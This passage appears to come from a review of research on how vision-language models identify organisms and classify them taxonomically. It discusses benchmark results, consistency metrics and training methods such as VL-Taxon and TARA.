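| Class | 0.100 | 0.545 | 0.49 | 0.874 |
| Order | 0.111 | 0.541 | 0.48 | 0.821 |
| Family | 0.060 | 0.382 | 0.34 | 0.775 |
| Genus | 0.035 | 0.247 | 0.22 | 0.691 |
| Scientific name | 0.001 | 0.123 | 0.12 | 0.544 |

Raw accuracy falls by a quarter from phylum to class, but lift, which leaves out the easy points, is no lower at class. Lift starts to decline below the level of order.

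The best general-purpose model tested scored 0.269 on scientific names, about half of BioCLIP 2's score. The comparison favours BioCLIP 2, which chose from a fixed list of names and was trained on the same collection that the test images came from. Bio-VQA also excluded commercial models and did not let the other general-purpose models reason in writing before answering.

The models gave an organism's correct common name 3.9% of the time when they had to supply it themselves, and 64.5% of the time when they chose from four options. Rayeed and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the names but can't retrieve them. Their conclusion is only partly convincing, because the three wrong options were random members of the same taxonomic class. If the options for a bird are a hummingbird, an owl, a penguin and a duck, a model can choose correctly without being able to identify the species.

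### Relatives or lookalikes

On average, the models in the table named the right family for 38.2% of the pictures and the right species for 12.3%, so for at least 25.9% they named the right family but not the right species. Like the mammal results for GPT-5.2, this suggests that many errors are close to the right answer in the taxonomy, as expected under either account.

Another part of Bio-VQA removes taxonomy from the comparison. The models saw two photographs of the same species, such as two leopards or two whale sharks, and had to decide whether they showed the same individual. In the hardest version, Rayeed and colleagues paired different individuals whose DINOv2 features were very similar, and pictures of one individual whose features were very different. They scored the answers with

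d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of "same" answers for pairs that show one individual, F is that share for pairs that show two, and z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. Guessing gives 0. A model that answers "same" for 40% of the matching pairs and 60% of the others gets −0.51.

Seventeen of the 18 models scored below 0, meaning they tended to treat different animals that looked alike as the same animal, and two pictures of one animal as different animals. A specialist model for recognising individuals failed in the same way on zebras. This is good evidence that similar poses, lighting and backgrounds can mislead these models. But the test was about telling individuals apart, not species, and a model that confuses two similar leopards might still distinguish an opossum from a cacomistle.

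### Answers that contradict each other

If a model identified a species by finding its place in a taxonomy, it should know the order and family of any plant it can name. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, checked this with about a million four-choice questions. Each question asked for one rank, and the three wrong options were the labels that SigLIP rated as most similar to the picture. Their main score counts a picture as correct only if the model gets every rank right:

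HCA = (1/N) Σ_i Π_j c_ij

where N is the number of pictures and c_ij is 1 if the answer for picture i at rank j is correct and 0 otherwise. HCA stands for hierarchical consistent accuracy, but a low score doesn't always mean inconsistency. A model that called the opossum a cacomistle, a member of the raccoon family and a carnivore would be perfectly consistent and still score 0. The contradictions appear where the species is right and a higher rank is wrong. The last column of the table, worked out from the other two, gives their share for the plants in iNaturalist.

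| Model | Species correct | All ranks correct | Correct species with an error higher up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.6% | 17.7% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.0% | 32.8% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 35.5% | 44% |
| BioCLIP 2 | 95.3% | 37.9% | 60% |

Some of these contradictions come from luck. With four options, a model that doesn't know the plant still picks the right species a quarter of the time, but may then get the family wrong. Luck can't explain much of BioCLIP 2's result, because the model nearly always chose the right species. It compares the picture with each name separately, so the best-matching order need not contain the best-matching species. Even a model trained on taxonomic labels can thus recognise a species without reliably placing it in the tree.

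Birds were easier. On a collection of 200 species, GPT-4o named 87.3% correctly and got every rank right for 82.0%.

### Whether the picture or the language is at fault

Open vision-language models join an image encoder to a language model, as does the model that Xu and colleagues built from DINOv2 and Qwen3. To find out where the errors arise, Tan and colleagues trained linear classifiers, one for each taxonomic rank, on the features inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On plants and birds, these classifiers did better than the model itself at naming species and at getting every rank right. This comparison is somewhat unequal, because the classifiers had learned from labelled examples of each rank and the model answered without that training. The classifiers did about equally well on features from just after the encoder and from the last layer of the language model, so the visual information was available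 throughout.

Tan and colleagues then replaced each picture with the species' name and asked the same questions in text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got every rank right for only 64.2% of the plants, 52.1% of the animals and 63.9% of the birds. Since it made these mistakes without images, the language model is clearly one source of error, and Tan and colleagues call it the bottleneck for open models. A model's text scores also correlated with its visual scores across taxonomies (0.80 to 0.91), but each figure is based on only a handful of taxonomies.

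GPT-4o is an exception. Given the names, it got every rank right for 96.9% of the animals and 98.8% of the birds. Given pictures of animals, it got every rank right for only 43.0%, although it chose the right species for 63.8%. A lack of taxonomic knowledge can't explain most of that gap. Perhaps the model answers each question directly from the picture instead of first identifying the animal and then working out its taxonomic order.

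*Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning*, by Li, Zheng and Ling (2026), gives some support to this explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give a plant's classification at every taxonomic rank from its picture. The model got every rank right for 79.1% of the plants whose species it named correctly. This rose to 99.5% when the prompt included the species.

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with factual questions about plants and animals, such as where an insect is native. For 13% to 21% of the questions, depending on the model, the model recognised the species but failed to answer until the question named the species. The recognition check was easy to pass, because the model only had to accept the right name and reject three random ones from the same broad group.

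### Training with the taxonomy

A model can be trained to identify the species before answering a question about any other rank. VL-Taxon, a system by Li, Zheng and Ling, works down the ranks to a species, then uses that species to answer the question. They trained it in two steps on ten pictures of each of 3,771 plant species. The model first learned to imitate worked examples, then was trained on other species with a reward for each correct answer.

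| | Plants: species | Plants: all ranks | Animals: species | Animals: all ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.6% | 17.7% | 41.3% | 19.4% |
| VL-Taxon | 74.4% | 63.0% | 60.7% | 43.7% |

The gain on animals is more interesting because this training included no animals. Pictures of plants are unlikely to have taught the model to tell beetles apart, so it probably learned to make better use of what it had learned earlier. Reasoning through the taxonomy doesn't seem to have improved its recognition of animal species, since a version trained without written reasoning named slightly more of them (62.1%). However, that version got every rank right less often (41.0%).

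In an earlier attempt at such training, the model only imitated worked examples and learned to begin every list with "Plantae", the plant kingdom. It then classified animals as plants, and the share of animals with every rank correct fell to 4.3%.

He, Tan and Peng (2026), in *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models*, used BioCLIP 2 as a teacher instead. Their method, TARA, adjusts a vision-language model so that its internal features resemble BioCLIP 2's features for the same picture. For the visual part, it minimises

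L = −(1/N) Σ_i cos(P(e_i), y_i)

where e_i is the model's list of features for part i of the picture, y_i is BioCLIP 2's, N is the number of parts, and P is a small network that converts one kind of list into the other. A second term does the same for the start of the answer and BioCLIP 2's embedding of the correct label. Training alternates between this and rewards for correct answers.

Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, identified every rank correctly for 6.5% of plants at first, 9.2% with rewards alone and 12.8% with TARA. The visual features changed little. A linear classifier that used the average of the image features identified 84.4% of test pictures without TARA and 85.9% with it.

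He and colleagues also tested insects photographed on expeditions in Central and South America. Some belonged to species with few or no public pictures, and many were probably new to science, so this is much closer to a test on unseen species than one using iNaturalist photographs. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| | Order | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Known species, with TARA | 41.6 | 25.5 |
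| Novel species, with TARA | 33.5 | 12.7 |
| Novel species, rewards only | 23.3 | 11.5 |

TARA appears to help identify the orders of novel insects, but hardly their families. Even the gain for orders is uncertain, because He et al. report identical scores without TARA for known and novel species, which is unlikely for two different sets of images.

The difference between known and novel species under TARA doesn't depend on those figures. For novel insects, the score for order was about a fifth lower than for known ones, and the score for family was half as high. The score for order may have fallen less because a single conspicuous feature often reveals an insect's order. Hard wing cases, for example, suggest a beetle even if nobody has described the species, and a model can use them without having learned anything about descent. ChatGPT's answer for the Colombian opossum was also correct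 down to "mammal", which fur alone would have been enough to indicate.
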